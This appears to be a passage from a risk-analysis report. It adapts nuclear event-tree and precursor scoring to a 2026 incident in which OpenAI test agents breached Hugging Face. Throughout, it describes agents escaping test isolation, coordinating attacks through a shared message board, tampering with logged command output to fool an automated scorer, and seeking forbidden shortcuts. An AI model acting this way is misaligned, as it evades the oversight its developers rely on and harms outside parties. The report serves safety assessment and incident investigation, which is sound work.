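In the tree so far, the three barriers fail independently, each one time in ten, so all three fail together with probability 0.001. If a tenth of each barrier's failures instead come from one cause that defeats all three, that cause occurs with probability 0.01. The shared cause alone then makes a joint failure ten times as likely as the original estimate.

| Share of failures from the common cause | Score if each barrier fails 1 time in 10 | Score if each fails 1 time in 2 |
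|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.28 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Shared causes of failure change an estimate most when the safeguards are good. If half of the failures are shared, the optimistic score rises fiftyfold, while the pessimistic one roughly doubles. The claim that three safeguards each work 90% of the time is therefore much easier to justify than the claim that all three fail together only once in 1,000 times.

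The breach suggests at least two possible shared causes. The alert that revealed OpenAI's agents on July 19 came from their attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI could not have learned of its role that way either. The last two barriers in the tree are therefore not fully independent.

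Tampering with records could also defeat both monitoring and later investigation, because both may depend on the same logs. METR found that agents had altered the recorded output of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests, and the alterations were aimed at the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may concern different records, but an analyst would have to check this before treating monitoring and investigation as independent. OpenAI concludes that safeguards against such agents must overlap and be independent of one another.

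### What could stand in for the NRC's accident models

An NRC analyst would have started from the plant's model instead of drawing this tree from scratch. Researchers have proposed three approaches that might one day serve the same purpose for AI, and each would incorporate the Hugging Face breach differently.

Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization, published a scenario method in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues summarize it, the analyst multiplies how often someone starts an attack by the chance that every step succeeds and by the harm that follows. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts then use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much the model would change each factor. A program draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the expected damage per year. In a companion paper, Steve Barrett and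 others applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The breach would provide direct evidence for some of the model's steps, such as how likely a capable agent is to turn a leaked password into deeper access. It fits poorly at the start of the model, because the cyber version begins with the number of human attackers and how often each one attacks, and nobody meant to attack Hugging Face. The modelers would need a new scenario that starts with a developer's own test.

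An earlier paper led by Jackson proposed a Bayesian network, which handles shared causes well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents are secretly cooperating, and that each of two safeguards has an 80% chance of failing if they are and a 10% chance if they are not. Before any incident, each safeguard has a 17% chance of failing. When the first one fails, the probability that agents are cooperating rises to 47%, and the expected failure rate of the second rises to 43%, even though it has not been tested. On June 27, that calculation would have been a reason to distrust the safeguards that had not failed.

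A Bayesian network needs a large number of inputs. For a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes, it needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes, and no one has data for most of them. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it has trouble representing defenders and attackers who respond to each other, as OpenAI's staff and agents did in early July.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt reactor-style risk assessment into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors write down each path to harm with its evidence and assumptions, place its likelihood in a broad band, and get a report card that adds up the results. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI needs a failure probability that changes over time, because a system may discover new ways to fail. An incident would count as evidence against a written assumption, for example that agents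 in separate test environments cannot communicate. Because the bands are wide, a fairly serious incident might leave the likelihood in the same band, and the note about the broken assumption could then be more useful than the score.

Wisakanto's workbook is probably the easiest to start with, since an assessor can fill it in with little data. The scenario method and the network calculate more but require probabilities that nobody has measured. None of the three yet matches the NRC's plant models.

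### Combining the evidence and checking the model

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to make such models trustworthy. They sort the evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgment, and say that nobody has a principled way to combine the three. Benchmarks show that a model can do something but give little information about how often it will. Incident records often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts cannot give well-grounded estimates without data from the other two.

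Some modelers use language models to simulate scarce experts. Workshop participants saw promise in this but warned that it is circular, because the tool that estimates the risk is built from the same technology that poses it. The Hugging Face breach gives some support to that worry, since the agents there put much of their effort into deceiving an automated judge.

The workshop's preferred way to handle uncertainty is to use several models and compare them. Weather forecasters do this by weighting each model by its past accuracy. If one model scored the breach at 0.001 and another at 0.125, an equal average would be 0.063, nearly all of it from the higher score. AI modelers don't have the steady supply of outcomes that forecasters use to improve their weights, but they could compare models on the earlier stages, which happen more often. For example, a model that predicts agents will escape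 isolation in one large test out of 100 would quickly lose weight if they escaped in three out of 20.

Risk models with very different totals may still rank the same safeguard as most helpful, and the workshop participants thought such agreement could be more useful than an accurate total. They also suggested checking a model one piece at a time. For example, researchers can measure in a trial how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the model's figure.

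Most participants thought analysts should update a model when the evidence changes, such as after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable system, as well as on fixed dates. Analysts can do this only if they have listed the model's assumptions, because otherwise they will not notice that an event has made one false.

### A new number or a new branch

An incident can change a probability in the tree or show that the tree lacks a branch. The failure of OpenAI's network isolation partly calls for changing a probability, since any analyst would have listed isolation as a barrier that might fail. The cooperation between agents requires a new branch if the tree treats each agent as a separate attacker.

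Leaving information sharing between agents out of an event tree can matter more than any of the probabilities in it. Suppose that an attack has five steps and that an agent has a one in ten chance of managing each. A lone agent would complete the attack about once in 100,000 tries. If 50 agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.05%. If they share what they find, the group needs only one success on each step, and its chance is about 97%. To get that result from a tree that treats the agents as isolated, an analyst would have to raise the chance of each step from 10% to 58%. The tree would then overstate what one agent can do alone, and it would still be wrong for a group of 10.

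Analysts should therefore redraw the tree before they update its numbers. One practical test is whether they can describe the event using only the existing branches. If they can't, the old exposure data may also need another look, because nobody was counting what turned out to matter, such as past tests in which agents shared a common service.

The repairs of July 5–6 show the danger of treating a gap as a single faulty part. Responders closed the routes that agents had used, but new agents found another about two days later. An analyst who had marked isolation as repaired would have given credit to a barrier that nobody had tested against agents trying to get around it.

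Analysts can't make a tree complete, but they can estimate how incomplete it is. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of events. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If 11 of the 44 were one of a kind, the next incident would have about a one in four chance of needing a new branch. Analysts would first have to sort the incidents into types, and a finer classification would give a higher estimate.

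### Discounting evidence from older models

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25, and other models have since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable. How much the breach says about the next model depends on how alike they are. Analysts can express this with a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose that a Gamma(a, b) prior describes the rate of some event for a new model, and that older models produced k such events in an exposure of T. The posterior is then

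Gamma(a + wk, b + wT)

Setting w = 1 counts the old evidence in full, and setting w = 0 ignores it. Statisticians call a prior weighted this way a power prior.

Suppose, for illustration, that older models caused one outside breach in 45 large cyber tests. For the new model, the analyst starts from a weak prior of Gamma(1, 5 tests), whose mean is 0.2 breaches per test.

| Weight w | Posterior | Expected breaches per test | Upper end of 95% interval |
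|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamma(2, 50) | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | Gamma(1.2, 14) | 0.086 | 0.29 |

Here the lower weight doubles the estimate, because it discounts the 44 tests without a breach along with the one breach. A lower weight moves the estimate toward the prior, so it is not always the cautious choice. If the prior were Gamma(1, 50), with a mean of 0.02, and the older models had caused five breaches in 50 tests, the estimate would be 0.06 with w = 1 and only 0.033 with w = 0.2.

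The weight need not be a guess. If the rate of an event typically changes by some factor between one generation of models and the next, let σ be the natural logarithm of that factor. A record of k events fixes the logarithm of the old rate with a variance of about 1/k, and the change of generation adds σ². This gives a rough rule:

w ≈ 1/(1 + kσ²)

If rates typically change threefold, σ is about 1.1. One old incident then has a weight of 0.45, while ten old incidents have a weight of 0.08 each and together count for less than one incident with the new model. A threefold change is not extreme, since GPT-6 Astra's rate of unsanctioned attacks in AISI's September tests was more than four times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

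A single weight for the whole tree is too crude. OpenAI rebuilt the isolation around its tests, so the old isolation failures should count for little. Both models that took part looked for forbidden shortcuts when a task was impossible, so evidence about that habit should get a higher weight. Hugging Face's response did not depend on which model attacked, although a more capable model might have moved faster.

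Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of systems, which amounts to setting w = 0 for quiet periods. Similarly, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically once they no longer do. An analyst could apply this rule to a barrier by setting w to zero as soon as somebody changes the barrier or finds a way around it.

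### Choosing the unit of exposure

Nuclear analysts generally agree on measuring exposure in reactor-years. For the Hugging Face breach, exposure could be the number of tests, agents or hours, and the choice changes the forecast. Suppose a company runs 20 tests of 10,000 agents each and has one breach. The next year it runs 20 tests of 100,000 agents each. It should expect one breach that year if it measures exposure in tests and ten if it measures exposure in agents.

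Counting agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, and the usual formula, which treats agents as independent, would give a 95% interval of 2.2% to 2.5%. But the agents were following one another. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board before the attack joined in. The same test without a message board might have produced no attackers, so the 700 attackers amount to one very large event.

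The best unit would be based on what drives the behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they could work. Hours spent on unsolved tasks would therefore be a much better measure than the number of agents. Only the developer can count those hours, and METR could not publish some of its figures because OpenAI treats them as trade secrets.

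### Who should do the scoring

A developer that scores its own incidents has an obvious interest in the barrier probabilities and a less obvious one in the weight w. After a breach, it benefits from a low w, which it can justify by saying that it has retired the model responsible. After a quiet year, it benefits from a high w, because the clean record then carries over to its next product. Either argument can sound reasonable on its own, so somebody should set the rule for w and the unit of exposure before the next incident.

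The METR investigation shows both the access a voluntary arrangement can provide and its limits. OpenAI gave the three researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. But OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that while drafting the report, it was aware that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. The investigators could establish how the agents behaved, but their scope excluded the questions needed to fill in the event tree, such as how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's response was.

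METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Barkett and colleagues want a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently of the regulator and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors who would review a company after any serious incident. Their proposal would limit conflicts of interest through standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

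The experts at Jackson's workshop suggested that developers build the basic risk models and that outside evaluators test and challenge them. No organization would audit a model it had helped build. Trusted technical bodies would get the full details and the public would get a summary, because a complete attack tree is also useful to attackers. The experts also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before fixing it.

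The NRC's procedure is the closest precedent for scoring. The regulator calculates the score, and the plant's owner can dispute it. An AI version could require developers to hand over logs and exposure counts while an outside body maintained the tree and set the probabilities. That body would need people who understand both AI and the systems AI might attack, and workshop participants said such people are scarce.

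An AI precursor program would also have to work quickly. The Duane Arnold analysis took almost seven months. At that pace, a score for the Hugging Face breach would appear in February 2027, but OpenAI withdrew the model in July 2026. The NRC's faster procedure, which takes several days, would suit AI better. Analysts could save the full analysis for incidents that need a new branch.
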